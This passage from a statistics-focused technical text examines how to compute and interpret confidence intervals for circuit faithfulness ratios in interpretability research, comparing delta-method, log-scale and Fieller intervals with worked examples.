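The tiny denominator on prompt 78 and the positive correlation for the raw gap both fit Wu and colleagues' view that such variation is "largely benign".

However, a score of 20 or 80 requires more than a long tail of missing edges. It also requires contributions of opposite sign that nearly cancel in the full model. If all edges pushed in the same direction, a circuit containing some of them would recover between 0% and 100% of the response (ignoring interactions between edges), and its unfaithfulness would not exceed 1. Suppose instead that some edges contribute 0.30 and others −0.29, leaving a denominator of 0.01. A circuit that keeps all of the 0.30 but only −0.10 of the −0.29 changes the output by 0.20, so its faithfulness is 20. The small denominator exaggerates the error, but the circuit does lack two thirds of the opposing contributions. Such omissions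 can matter, as the heads missing from the IOI circuit did for GPT-2 small's wrong answers.

The correlations describe a tendency across prompts, so they cannot show whether a high unfaithfulness score on a particular prompt reflects a large gap. A score of 80 could come from a gap of 0.08 and a denominator of 0.001, or from a gap of 0.8 and a denominator of 0.01. The first gap hardly matters, but the second is very large for a difference in probabilities, and only the raw gap can distinguish the two cases.

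An appendix to the same paper contains a weak prompt with a large gap. On "The teachers the parent", GPT-2 small favours the right verb form by 0.120, and the circuit found on that prompt favours it by 0.072. Wu and colleagues also tested a circuit found on a differently built prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and". That circuit scored −0.224 on the teachers prompt, clearly favouring the wrong form. In the reverse test, the score on the senators prompt fell only from 0.353 to 0.257. The gap was therefore over three times larger on the prompt where the model's preference was weaker. Wu and colleagues use this example to argue that different templates rely on different circuits, and their correlations compare prompts within one template. But many test sets mix templates, and there a bad score on a weak prompt may well reflect a circuit that does not fit that prompt.

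The statistical problem remains even where "benign" is a fair word, since a harmless outlier distorts an average as much as a meaningful one.

### The denominator t-ratio

The ratio of means never divides by a single prompt's Y, but it does divide by an average estimated from a sample. The denominator t-ratio measures how clearly that average differs from zero:

denominator t-ratio = mean(Y) / standard error of mean(Y)

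With the standard deviation of 1.45 assumed above, 100 IOI prompts give a standard error of 0.145 and a t-ratio of about 25. If the model can barely do the task, with an average logit difference of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, 100 prompts give a t-ratio of only 1.5. About 7% of such samples would have a negative average, which reverses the sign of the denominator, and others would have an average so close to zero that the ratio becomes huge. With 1,600 prompts, the t-ratio would be 6 and a negative average would be almost impossible.

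*Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006) reduces the ratio of any two jointly normal variables to a standard form, (a + x) / (b + y), where x and y are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant b is the denominator's mean divided by its standard deviation. For the ratio on a single IOI prompt, b is about 2.5 however many prompts the researcher collects, but for the ratio of means, b is the denominator t-ratio, which grows with the square root of the number of prompts, from 25 at 100 prompts to 250 at 10,000.

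In theory, the ratio of two normally distributed averages has no finite mean either. At b = 25, though, a denominator near zero would never occur in practice, and Marsaglia notes that normal approximations work for many of the ratios people encounter. *A Note on the Ratio of Two Normally Distributed Variables* gives a more specific limit for a transformed version of the ratio, which is approximately normal if the denominator's standard deviation is less than 0.39 times its mean (a t-ratio above about 2.6). A ratio that meets this condition can still be very imprecise, because the condition concerns only the shape of the distribution.

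### Lessons from mediation analysis

Statisticians in other fields have long worked with very similar ratios. Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as how much of a health campaign's effect on smoking is due to a change in attitudes. The "proportion mediated" is the effect through that variable divided by the total effect, much as faithfulness is the effect through the circuit divided by the effect of the whole model.

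Mackinnon, Warsi and Dwyer (1995), in *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures*, simulated data with known effects for 64 combinations of parameters and sample sizes from 10 to 5,000, with 500 repetitions. The standard error formulas for the mediated effect agreed closely from a sample of about 50, except when the cause was binary. Accurate estimates of the proportion mediated and its variance needed a sample of at least 500. The ratio of the mediated effect to the unmediated effect was not stable until the sample reached 2,000. It makes sense that this ratio needs more data than the proportion mediated, which divides by the total effect. If 80% of an effect is mediated, the unmediated part is only a fifth of that total.

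Many applied researchers ignore this threshold. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a scoping review, found 21 papers that estimated the proportion mediated from fewer than 500 participants. The review also warns that the proportion can look impressive when both effects are too small to matter. In these situations, it suggests reporting only the mediated effect with a confidence interval. For a circuit, the equivalent would be reporting X and Y in logits.

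The figure of 500 does not carry over to prompts, because the required sample size depends on the size and variability of the effect. Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues write in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* that the proportion needs large samples, large effects, or both. The denominator t-ratio combines these two requirements in one number, so it is easier to transfer between fields. In the paper's simulations, measures that divide the mediated effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, instead of by the total effect, had less bias and better intervals than the proportion, presumably because a standard deviation does not approach zero just because the average effect does. However, these measures do not express the mediated effect as a share of the total effect.

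### How large should the t-ratio be?

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as cholesterol level, that might stand in for a later outcome, such as a heart attack. In *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) proposed estimating the proportion of a treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. They estimate the treatment effect with and without adjusting for the surrogate, then divide the reduction by the unadjusted effect.

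Freedman and colleagues used a trial of 3,806 men to estimate the proportion of a cholesterol-lowering drug's effect on heart disease that was explained by changes in cholesterol. The drug's effect was −0.261 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.122, so the denominator's t-ratio was about 2.1. After adjustment for cholesterol, the effect was −0.131. The reduction of 0.130, which is the numerator, was 2.3 times its standard error. Both parts of the ratio were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the estimated proportion of 0.50 had a 95% interval from 0.07 to 5.91, which Freedman and colleagues called "too wide to convey any useful information".

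They concluded that the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error. To support this, they considered a surrogate that explains all of the effect and calculated how often the lower end of the 95% interval for the share explained would lie above one half, or above three quarters. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.9 between the two effect estimates, roughly that of the cholesterol trial.

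| Denominator t-ratio | Chance of proving at least half | Chance of proving at least three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 92% | 25% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 48% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 73% |

Four standard errors are therefore enough only for a modest claim. With Hanna and colleagues' threshold of 85%, the same formula gives a required t-ratio of about 19 for a 90% chance of success. But circuits have an advantage over clinical trials. The formula assumes that the unexplained remainder is as noisy as the total effect, whereas a circuit's remainder, Y − X, may vary much less than Y because the circuit and the model run on the same prompts. If the remainder's standard error were 30% of Y's and the remainder were uncorrelated with Y, a t-ratio of about 7 would be enough.

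Freedman (2001), in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*, compared two interval methods by simulation and concluded that the ratio would probably be of limited use for judging surrogates in clinical trials, but useful in epidemiology. Freedman's earlier paper with coauthors suggests this is because effects that are large relative to their standard errors are common in observational cohort studies, while effects in long-term prevention trials have generally been smaller.

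A confidence interval can be bounded and look moderate even when the denominator is very uncertain. Molenberghs (2022) gives an example in his slides on *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. The treatment effect, which is the denominator, was 4.12 with a standard error of 2.32, a t-ratio of only 1.8. The surrogate explained an estimated 0.65 of this effect, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.51. This interval is much narrower than the cholesterol interval, even though its denominator is less certain, probably because the two were calculated differently. The interval in the slides is symmetric around its estimate, whereas Freedman and colleagues used Fieller's method, which can produce asymmetric intervals, and unbounded ones when the denominator could be zero.

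### How a baseline changes the denominator

When the metric subtracts an empty-circuit baseline B, the t-ratio to check is the one for the average of Y − B, which can be higher or lower than the one for the average of Y.

A baseline close to the full model's score shrinks the denominator and makes the result very sensitive to the baseline's exact value. With X = 0.8 and Y = 1.0, the circuit's faithfulness score is 0.75 if B is 0.2, 0.5 if B is 0.6, and −1 if B is 0.9. The baseline can be this high when the corrupted prompt still leads the model towards the original answer. This may have happened in Wu and colleagues' agreement template, where the second noun is plural in both the clean and corrupted prompts and could make the model favour a plural verb both times.

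Subtracting a baseline can make the denominator smaller but more certain, because the subtraction can also remove noise. Suppose Y has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2 over 100 prompts, which gives a t-ratio of 5. If the baseline B has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.9, the average of Y − B is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.9 between Y and B, the standard deviation of Y − B is only 0.88 and the t-ratio rises to 9.1. If they are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 2.76 and the t-ratio falls to 2.9. A high correlation is plausible for a task like IOI. If the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" regardless of context, that raises the logit difference on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and the subtraction cancels it.

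Corruptions that reverse the right answer, such as the one that gave a denominator of 8.0 on the flowers prompt, would probably raise the t-ratio too. The score is then statistically steadier but less sensitive to the circuit's shortfall. Zeroing activations in tests of sparse autoencoders is an extreme case of both effects.

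## Delta-method intervals

The ratio of means divides one sample average by another, so the simple formula for the standard error of an average does not apply to it directly. The delta method approximates the ratio with a linear function of the two averages, which is nearly correct when both are close to their population values. Under this approximation, the error in the ratio is an ordinary average, and the simple formula applies.

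In this section, R is the ratio of the population means, μX / μY, and no longer the per-prompt ratio. Its sample estimate is R̂ = mean(X) / mean(Y).

### From a quotient to an average

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function near a point by using its slopes at that point. For the quotient x / y at the population means, the slope in x is 1 / μY and the slope in y is −μX / μY², which equals −R / μY. If the sample average of X is too high by a small amount a, the ratio rises by a / μY. If the average of Y is too high by b, the ratio falls by about R × b / μY. Adding the two effects gives

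R̂ − R ≈ [(mean(X) − μX) − R × (mean(Y) − μY)] / μY

Since μX = R × μY, the population means inside the brackets cancel:

R̂ − R ≈ (mean(X) − R × mean(Y)) / μY

The numerator is now the average of a single quantity, which has one value per prompt and is called the residual:

e = X − R × Y

The average of e over n independent prompts has a standard error of SD(e) / √n, where SD is the standard deviation. Dividing by the constant μY divides the standard error by μY too. A researcher knows neither R nor μY, so the usable formula replaces them with their estimates:

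standard error of R̂ = SD(e) / (√n × mean(Y)), where e = X − R̂ × Y

The 95% interval is R̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

*Which Effect of Race?* (2026), a paper on causal inference, reaches the same approximation from an exact identity:

R̂ − R = (mean(X) − R × mean(Y)) / mean(Y)

This differs from the Taylor version only in dividing by the sample mean of Y, mean(Y), instead of the population mean, μY. The only approximation is therefore replacing mean(Y) with μY. This is harmless when the two differ by a few percent, and the denominator t-ratio indicates whether a difference that small is likely.

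A residual is the amount, in logits, by which the circuit's score on a prompt exceeds or falls short of its usual share of Y. It does not explode when Y is small. In the earlier example of five prompts, the fifth had a per-prompt ratio of 6.0, but its residual is only 0.6 − 0.851 × 0.1 = 0.515. The other four residuals lie between −0.26 and 0.10. The formula gives a standard error of 0.05 for the ratio of means, while the mean of ratios has a standard error of 1.04 on the same data. (Five prompts are too few to trust either figure.)

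Survey statisticians use the residual formula for ratios such as grain yield per acre, estimated from a sample of fields of different sizes. It is also common in online experiments, where companies show two versions of a product to different users. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes how Microsoft's testing platform uses the delta method every day. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) also treats the method as standard for ratio metrics, but in practice prefers a jackknife. The jackknife recomputes the metric with one block of data left out at a time, so it needs no new formula for each metric.

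*KBF* (2026), which audits language models available only through an API, applies the residual formula to a ratio of two averages and treats each batch of requests as one unit. Its stated conditions include independent batches and a denominator well away from zero. Prompts that share a template may not be independent, in which case the standard error has to be clustered by template.

### Two circuits with the same score

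Suppose a researcher tests two circuits on 100 prompts each. In both cases, X and Y each have a standard deviation of 2, and their covariance is 3 (a correlation of 0.75). The means of X and Y are 3.2 and 4 in case A and 0.4 and 0.5 in case B, so the ratio of means is 0.8 in both.

The variance of the residual follows from the rule for the variance of a difference:

Var(e) = Var(X) − 2R × Cov(X, Y) + R² × Var(Y) = 4 − 4.8 + 2.56 = 1.76

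Its square root is 1.33, so the average residual has a standard error of 0.133 logits in both cases. Dividing by 4 gives case A a standard error of 0.033 and an interval from 0.735 to 0.865. Dividing by 0.5 gives case B a standard error of 0.265 and an interval from 0.28 to 1.32.

Case A's interval is narrow, but it still includes Hanna and colleagues' threshold of 0.85. Case B's interval is so wide that the circuit could recover less than a third of the model's behaviour or overshoot it by almost a third. Case B's denominator is an eighth the size of case A's, so matching case A's precision would take 64 times as many prompts, or 6,400.

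### Why the covariance must stay

Some versions of the formula leave out the covariance. *Confidence interval for a ratio of parameters* (Guillot, 2017) omits it in code that compares the toxicity of two chemicals, which is correct because each estimate comes from a separate experiment. Omitting it is also correct when an online experiment compares two separate groups of users. But a circuit and the full model run on the same prompts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and these shared changes largely cancel in the ratio.

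Another shortcut divides every X by the overall average of Y and calculates an ordinary standard error, as if that average were a known constant. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, called this the zero-variance method and found it in several studies of how visual illusions affect grasping. The table compares both shortcuts with the full formula.

| Method | Standard error, A | Interval, A | Standard error, B | Interval, B |
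|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.033 | 0.735 to 0.865 | 0.265 | 0.28 to 1.32 |
| Covariance left out | 0.064 | 0.674 to 0.926 | 0.512 | −0.20 to 1.80 |
| Mean of Y treated as constant | 0.050 | 0.702 to 0.898 | 0.400 | 0.02 to 1.58 |

Leaving out the covariance nearly doubles the interval's width. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) makes the same comparison for scores that combine several metrics. In cases A and B, the width computed with all covariances is 0.52 times the width computed with variances alone.

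Treating the denominator as constant also makes the intervals too wide here, but in other data it makes them too narrow. This shortcut drops two terms from the variance, −2R × Cov(X, Y) and R² × Var(Y). In our cases the two terms add up to −2.24, so dropping them inflates the variance. If X and Y were uncorrelated, the terms would add up to 2.56, and the shortcut would give a standard error of 0.050 in case A instead of the correct 0.064. A nominal 95% interval would then cover the true ratio only about 87% of the time. In Franz's main simulations, which used uncorrelated variables, the shortcut failed whenever the denominator had a larger coefficient of variation than the numerator, even if the denominator was far from zero.

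In the extreme case, a circuit produces X = 3.2 on every prompt, whatever the model does. The shortcut then gives a standard error of zero, but mean(Y) still varies from sample to sample, and the full formula gives a standard error of 0.8 × 2 / (10 × 4) = 0.04.

### The second-order bias

The Taylor expansion above ignores curvature. Because 1 / y is curved, R̂ is slightly off target on average, even though both sample averages are unbiased. Keeping the next term of the expansion gives

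bias ≈ (R × Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)) / (n × mean(Y)²)

The bias is (3.2 − 3) / (100 × 16) = 0.0001 in case A and 0.2 / (100 × 0.25) = 0.008 in case B. Both are small, at 0.4% and 3% of their standard errors. Quadrupling the number of prompts cuts the bias to a quarter but only halves the standard error. The bias is zero to this order if Cov(X, Y) = R × Var(Y), for example when the circuit recovers the same share on average at every level of Y.

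The size of the bias also has an upper limit that does not depend on the expansion. Applying the covariance identity to repeated samples instead of prompts shows that the bias equals −Cov(R̂, mean(Y)) / μY. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size, so if R̂ has a finite mean and variance, the bias is at most 1/t standard errors of R̂, where t is the denominator t-ratio. This ratio is 4 / 0.2 = 20 in case A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 in case B, so the limits are 5% and 40% of a standard error.

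To correct for the bias, a researcher should subtract it. Deng and colleagues' printed algorithm adds it, although the expansion in *Delta Vectors Unify the Computation for Linear Model Treatment Effects* (2024) confirms that the term is the amount by which the estimate is too high on average. Adding it slightly improved coverage in some of Deng and colleagues' simulations, from 93.2% to 93.7% in one case with 20 observations per group. This is probably because low estimates of a ratio tend to have small standard errors, so the interval falls entirely below the true ratio more often than entirely above it, and moving it up helps. For cases like A and B, the correction is too small to matter whether it is added or subtracted.

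### Subtracting a baseline

When the metric subtracts an empty-circuit baseline B, the same derivation applies with X − B in place of X and Y − B in place of Y. Writing F for the baseline-subtracted faithfulness, the residual is

e = (X − B) − F × (Y − B) = X − F × Y − (1 − F) × B

and the standard error is SD(e) / (√n × mean(Y − B)). The calculation needs the value of B on each prompt, because B may vary together with X and Y. But the residual contains only the fraction 1 − F of the baseline. For a circuit with F = 0.95, only a twentieth of the baseline's variation enters the residual, and the baseline affects the interval mainly through the size of the denominator.

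Suppose case A has a baseline with an average of 0.4, a standard deviation of 1, and a covariance of 0.5 with both X and Y. Then F = 2.8 / 3.6 = 0.778. The residual's standard deviation barely changes, at 1.32, but the smaller denominator raises the standard error to 0.037. The interval runs from 0.706 to 0.850.

If the corruption reverses the right answer, so that the baseline averages −4.0 with the same spread and covariances, F rises to 0.9 and its standard error falls to 0.017. But F is about six standard errors below a perfect score of 1 in both versions, so the narrower interval is no better at showing that the circuit falls short of the full model. To test only for a shortfall, a researcher can set F = 1 in the residual, which removes the baseline and leaves X − Y.

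### Intervals on the log scale

An alternative is to build the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then convert its ends back. The logarithm turns the division into a subtraction, log R̂ = log mean(X) − log mean(Y), and the delta method gives

standard error of log R̂ = (standard error of R̂) / R̂

The standard error of log R̂ is 0.041 in case A and 0.332 in case B. To get the interval, the researcher multiplies and divides R̂ by the exponential of 1.96 standard errors, rather than adding and subtracting a margin. In case A the factor is 1.085 and the interval is 0.738–0.868, almost the same as before. In case B the factor is 1.92, and the interval changes from 0.28–1.32 to 0.42–1.53.

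The log version extends further above the estimate than below it, which suits a ratio that small denominators push upwards. It also stays consistent when the ratio is inverted to express how many times stronger the model is than the circuit, whereas the ordinary delta interval does not.

The log-scale interval works only if both averages are positive. Guillot describes it for variables that cannot be negative, but a logit difference can have either sign. The circuit that scored −0.17 in Rai and colleagues' tests therefore has no log ratio. A log-scale interval also can never include zero, so it cannot show that a circuit might recover nothing. The method is unreliable even for a positive average if it is close to zero, because the logarithm is steep there. In case B, mean(X) is only two standard errors above zero, so the log interval is no more reliable than the ordinary one.

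*Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (2026) uses the log version for a ratio of two survival probabilities. In an extreme case, one data set had an estimated survival of zero in the denominator, so the estimated ratio was infinite. The interval ran from 2.59 to infinity even after an adjustment for such estimates.

### When the approximation fails

With few prompts, SD(e) is uncertain, so the multiplier of 1.96 is too small. For 11 prompts, the number in one of Wu and colleagues' templates, the t distribution gives 2.23. Deng and colleagues tested how sample size affects the delta interval by simulating 10,000 data sets for each of several settings, with independent groups and normal, count or yes/no data. The interval's coverage was between 93.2% and 94.2% with 20 observations per group, and close to 95% in every setting with 200. However, none of the settings had a weak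 denominator. The lowest t-ratio, calculated from the formulas for the distributions, was about 4.5. The simulations therefore support the interval in case A but don't test case B.

Heavy tails are harder to detect because the sample may not contain the extreme observations. Suppose that on one prompt in 100 the circuit's score in case A is 20 logits higher than it would otherwise be. The true ratio is then 0.85. About 37% of samples of 100 prompts contain no such prompt, and their intervals centre on 0.80 with the usual standard error of 0.033. Roughly a third of these intervals miss 0.85, which alone produces an overall failure rate of 12%, more than twice the nominal 5%. Deng and colleagues also describe an Edgeworth correction, which adjusts the multiplier for skewed residuals, but it must estimate the skewness from the same sample.

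Guillot found much worse coverage in simulated tests on honeybees. Each simulation estimated the dose that kills half the bees for each of two chemicals, then divided one dose by the other. In the worst setting, with true doses of 2.2 and 20, the delta interval had 75% coverage with three batches of bees per dose and 77% with ten. Heavy tails are a likely cause. Guillot's code calculates each batch's lethal dose as a quotient of two fitted coefficients and then averages over batches, so the denominator is a mean of ratios. In the other four settings, coverage with ten batches was between 91% and 96%.

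The delta method can still be unreliable when the denominator's t-ratio is low. Franz's simulations support using it when that t-ratio is above 3. A stricter rule of thumb from survey sampling requires more than about 30 observations and averages that are both at least ten times their standard errors. Case A meets both criteria, with t-ratios of 16 for X and 20 for Y, while Case B meets neither, with t-ratios of 2 and 2.5.

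At a t-ratio of 2.5, the reported standard error is unstable. In 95% of repeated samples from case B, mean(Y) would lie between about 0.11 and 0.89. Even if SD(e) stayed at 1.33, the standard error would range from 0.15 to 1.23. In case A, the same calculation gives a range of 0.030 to 0.037.

This instability can raise or lower the coverage. If case B's figures were the true population values and the averages were normally distributed, the delta interval would contain 0.8 in about 99% of samples, because the estimates furthest from 0.8 tend to have very wide intervals. If the circuit instead produced X = 0.4 on every prompt, with the same Y, the coverage would be only 90%, and nearly all the intervals that missed the true ratio would lie entirely below it. At case A's t-ratio of 20, the coverage for such a constant circuit would be 95%. The nominal 95% coverage of a delta interval is therefore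 unreliable when the denominator is weak. A researcher can check the interval against exact inversion (Fieller's method), as *Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026) does for its energy ratios.

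## Fieller intervals

A delta interval is the estimated ratio plus or minus a margin. Fieller's method instead checks each possible value of the ratio and keeps those consistent with the data. The check does not divide by mean(Y), so the method still works when the denominator is weak. E. C. Fieller developed it in several papers between 1932 and 1954, including one on the standardisation of insulin.

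### Testing one value at a time

If the true ratio of means is r, then μX = r × μY, so X − r × Y has a population mean of zero. A researcher can test a value of r by calculating X − r × Y on each prompt, dividing the mean of these values by its standard error, and rejecting r if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

In case A, with averages of 3.2 and 4 over 100 prompts, r = 0.7 gives a mean of 3.2 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.4 logits, with a standard error of 0.133. The mean is 3.0 standard errors from zero, so the test rejects 0.7. With r = 0.75 the mean is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so 0.75 is in the Fieller set, which consists of every r that the test does not reject.

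The true ratio is one of these candidates. If the two averages are jointly normal, the test rejects it in 5% of samples, so the Fieller set contains it in the other 95%, however small μY is. (Strictly, the multiplier should come from the t distribution, which gives 1.98 for 100 prompts.)

A little algebra performs all the tests at once. Write VX and VY for the squared standard errors of the two averages and C for their covariance, which is Cov(X, Y) / n. With z = 1.96, the test keeps r if

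(mean(X) − r × mean(Y))² ≤ z² × (VX − 2r × C + r² × VY)

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic inequality in r:

(mean(Y)² − z² × VY) × r² − 2 × (mean(X) × mean(Y) − z² × C) × r + (mean(X)² − z² × VX) ≤ 0

The coefficient of r² equals mean(Y)² × (1 − g), where

g = z² × VY / mean(Y)² = z² / (denominator t-ratio)²

If the denominator t-ratio is above 1.96 in size, g is below 1. The quadratic is then negative between its two roots, and these are the ends of an ordinary interval. Ratsimalahelo (2024), in *Re examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters*, writes them in a form that makes the link to the delta method clear. With b = C / VY, which is the slope from regressing X on Y, the ends are

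[R̂ − g × b ± (z / mean(Y)) × √(VX − 2R̂ × C + R̂² × VY − g × (VX − C² / VY))] / (1 − g)

Setting g to zero gives exactly the delta interval. As g approaches 1, the division by 1 − g stretches the interval without limit.

### The three shapes

The table adds two cases with weaker denominators to cases A and B. All four have 100 prompts, standard deviations of 2 and a covariance of 3, so VX = VY = 0.04 and C = 0.03.

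| Case | mean(X) | mean(Y) | Denominator t-ratio | g | Fieller set | Delta interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 4 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.735 to 0.866 | 0.735 to 0.865 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.04 to 1.72 | 0.28 to 1.32 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.71 | Every number | −0.07 to 1.67 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.71 | Below −7.56 or above 1.76 | −0.15 to 6.82 |

In case A, the Fieller and delta intervals agree to within 0.001. In case B, the Fieller interval is the set of r satisfying 0.0963r² − 0.1695r + 0.0063 ≤ 0, and it is 62% wider than the delta interval.

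The lower ends in case B show that the Fieller interval is the one to believe. A ratio of zero means that μX is zero, and mean(X) is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, so it is just significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The Fieller interval agrees with this result, since its lower end is just above zero. The delta method puts zero three standard errors below the estimate, which greatly overstates the evidence that the circuit recovers anything.

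Fieller intervals are usually asymmetric around the estimate, by an amount that depends on the slope b. In case B, b is 0.75, close to the ratio of 0.8, so the interval extends 0.76 below the estimate and 0.92 above it. If the circuit instead produced X = 0.4 on every prompt, b would be zero and the interval would run from 0.45 to 3.70. These ends are 0.4 divided by the two ends of the interval for mean(Y), 0.892 and 0.108. The Fieller interval has 95% coverage for such a constant circuit because it extends further upwards than the delta interval, which lacks that coverage.

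In cases C and D, g is above 1 and the coefficient of r² is negative. The quadratic is then positive only between its roots, if it has any. Case D has two roots, and the Fieller set is everything outside them. Case C has no roots, so no value of r can be rejected. The largest t-statistic for any r is about 1.5. If g is exactly 1, the quadratic becomes a straight line and the set is unbounded on one side only.

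### A picture of the construction

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, derive the same sets by drawing. Plot mean(Y) on the horizontal axis and mean(X) on the vertical axis. The estimated ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Around the point, draw an ellipse whose shape comes from VX, VY and C, scaled so that its shadow on any line is the 95% interval for the average in that direction. Then draw the two tangents from the origin to the ellipse. They enclose a wedge, and the slopes of the lines inside the wedge are the Fieller set.

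The position of the ellipse determines the shape of the set:

- If the ellipse is clear of the vertical axis, the wedge contains no vertical line and the set is an interval.
- If it crosses the vertical axis but does not contain the origin, the wedge includes the vertical line. Slopes close to vertical can be hugely positive or hugely negative, so the set has two unbounded pieces.
- If it contains the origin, there are no tangents, and the set includes every slope.

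We can prove that the coverage is exact by projecting the plot along the line whose slope is the true ratio. The true pair of means and the origin both lie on this line, so they project to the same point. The line crosses the ellipse exactly when the ellipse's projection covers that point, which happens in 95% of samples. The argument needs a valid interval only for each one-dimensional projection, so it extends beyond normal data. Any valid method for the mean of X − r × Y yields an equally valid set for the ratio.

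A poor method for the mean yields a poor Fieller set. In von Luxburg and Franz's simulations with a nominal coverage of 90%, Fieller sets did well even when one variable had a strongly skewed exponential distribution and the sample had only 20 pairs. Coverage fell below 20% when the distributions had such heavy tails that their variance was infinite. This loss of coverage comes only from extreme values of X or Y, not from extreme per-prompt ratios.

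Readers who have only separate intervals for X and Y can use a rougher method based on the same picture. They can replace the ellipse with a rectangle formed by a 97.5% interval for each average. The resulting wedge has at least 95% coverage, whatever the correlation between the averages. In case A the interval is 0.62 to 1.03, about three times as wide as the Fieller interval, because the rectangle does not use the covariance.

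### Reading an unbounded set

In case C, the unbounded set accurately describes the data, though it can look like a failure of the method. The average logit difference is only 1.5 standard errors from zero in the full model and 1.2 in the circuit, so both true averages could be zero, and the ratio of zero to zero could be anything. The delta interval from −0.07 to 1.67 would wrongly suggest that the experiment had ruled out a faithfulness of 3.

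Case D's set excludes 0, 0.8 and 1, so we did learn something about the circuit. Franz describes sets like this as evidence that we learned little about the ratio from the experiment, which seems too pessimistic here. On average the circuit's logit difference is 0.7 higher than the model's, a gap of nearly five standard errors, so the circuit overshoots. The data don't determine how large the overshoot is relative to μY, or whether μY is positive. The delta interval includes 0, even though mean(X) is five standard errors above zero, and excludes 10, even though the data are consistent with it.

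A lower confidence level can make the set bounded. Case C's 80% Fieller set runs from −0.16 to 2.03, which is wider than the delta method's 95% interval. More prompts can also make the set bounded. If the averages stayed at 0.24 and 0.3, 400 prompts would raise the t-ratio to 3 and give a 95% interval from 0.26 to 1.41.

The Fieller set is unbounded exactly when mean(Y) is not significantly different from zero. This happens in 68% of samples if the true mean of Y is 1.5 standard errors from zero, in 29% at 2.5 standard errors, in 2% at 4, and practically never at 20.

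### Why bounded intervals cannot guarantee coverage

Three papers prove that these unbounded intervals are unavoidable. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, showed that for a class of statistical models no interval can have both positive guaranteed coverage and finite expected length. Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved that no procedure for the ratio of two normal means can always return bounded intervals and keep its confidence level, and that Fieller's solution is the only one with exact coverage within a large class of sensible procedures. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to many other models.

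If μX = 0.05 and μY = 0.001, the true ratio is 50, so a valid 95% procedure must include 50 in at least 95% of samples. But when the standard errors are 0.2, these samples look almost exactly like samples from a population where both means are zero. Even that small difference disappears as μY shrinks toward zero with μX kept 50 times as large. So when both means are zero, the procedure must still include 50 at least 95% of the time. The same argument applies to every other number, however far from zero, and a procedure that always returns bounded sets cannot include every number that often.

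Dufour concludes that any interval of the form "estimate plus or minus a fixed multiple of its standard error" has a minimum coverage of zero. Corrected standard errors, Edgeworth expansions and bootstraps have the same problem if their intervals are always bounded. *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* (Hwang and Liu, 1992) notes that in the models Gleser and Hwang studied, the minimum coverage is zero at any fixed sample size, so a larger sample does not solve the problem.

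"Guaranteed" here means in the worst case over all possible values of the two means. Suppose a circuit produces X = 1 on every prompt and mean(Y) has a standard error of 0.2. If μY is 0.01, the delta interval contains the true ratio of 100 in about 25% of samples. If μY is 0.001, coverage falls to 8%, and it approaches zero as μY shrinks further. A researcher who knows in advance that μY is far from zero can ignore these cases. For GPT-2 small on IOI, where 100 prompts already give a t-ratio of about 25, the theorem has no practical effect. It matters for tasks that the model barely performs and for baselines close to the full model's score.

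Tsao (1998) showed that reporting the result of Fieller's method only when it is bounded is not justified, because the minimum coverage among the bounded sets alone can be zero. The 95% coverage is over all samples, including those that give unbounded sets. If 40% of samples give the whole real line, which always contains the true ratio, the remaining sets need to contain it in only 55 of every 60 samples, or 92%. If 90% give the whole line, the rest need to contain it only half of the time. Dropping the tasks with unbounded sets therefore overstates confidence in the tasks that remain.

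### The penalised version

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means*, propose a method that always gives a bounded interval. They argue that Fieller's method wastes information, since the ratio makes sense only if μY is not zero. They therefore add a term, λ × log|μY|, to the log-likelihood of μY, which penalises values near zero. For a positive mean(Y), the new estimate is

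penalised mean(Y) = mean(Y) / 2 + √(mean(Y)² / 4 + λ × VY)

In case C, this raises the denominator from 0.3 to 0.40 and lowers its standard error from 0.20 to 0.16, so the t-ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The method also raises the numerator from 0.24 to 0.30 to offset most of the bias that the larger denominator would cause in the test of X − r × Y. It then solves Fieller's quadratic with the adjusted values.

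The resulting interval is always bounded if λ is at least z² / 4, or 0.96 for a 95% interval. As λ grows, the interval's width and coverage both shrink towards zero, so Wang, Xu and colleagues recommend the smallest λ that guarantees a bounded interval. With this λ, the interval is 0.15 to 1.45 in case B, between the delta and Fieller results, and −0.80 to 1.92 in case C.

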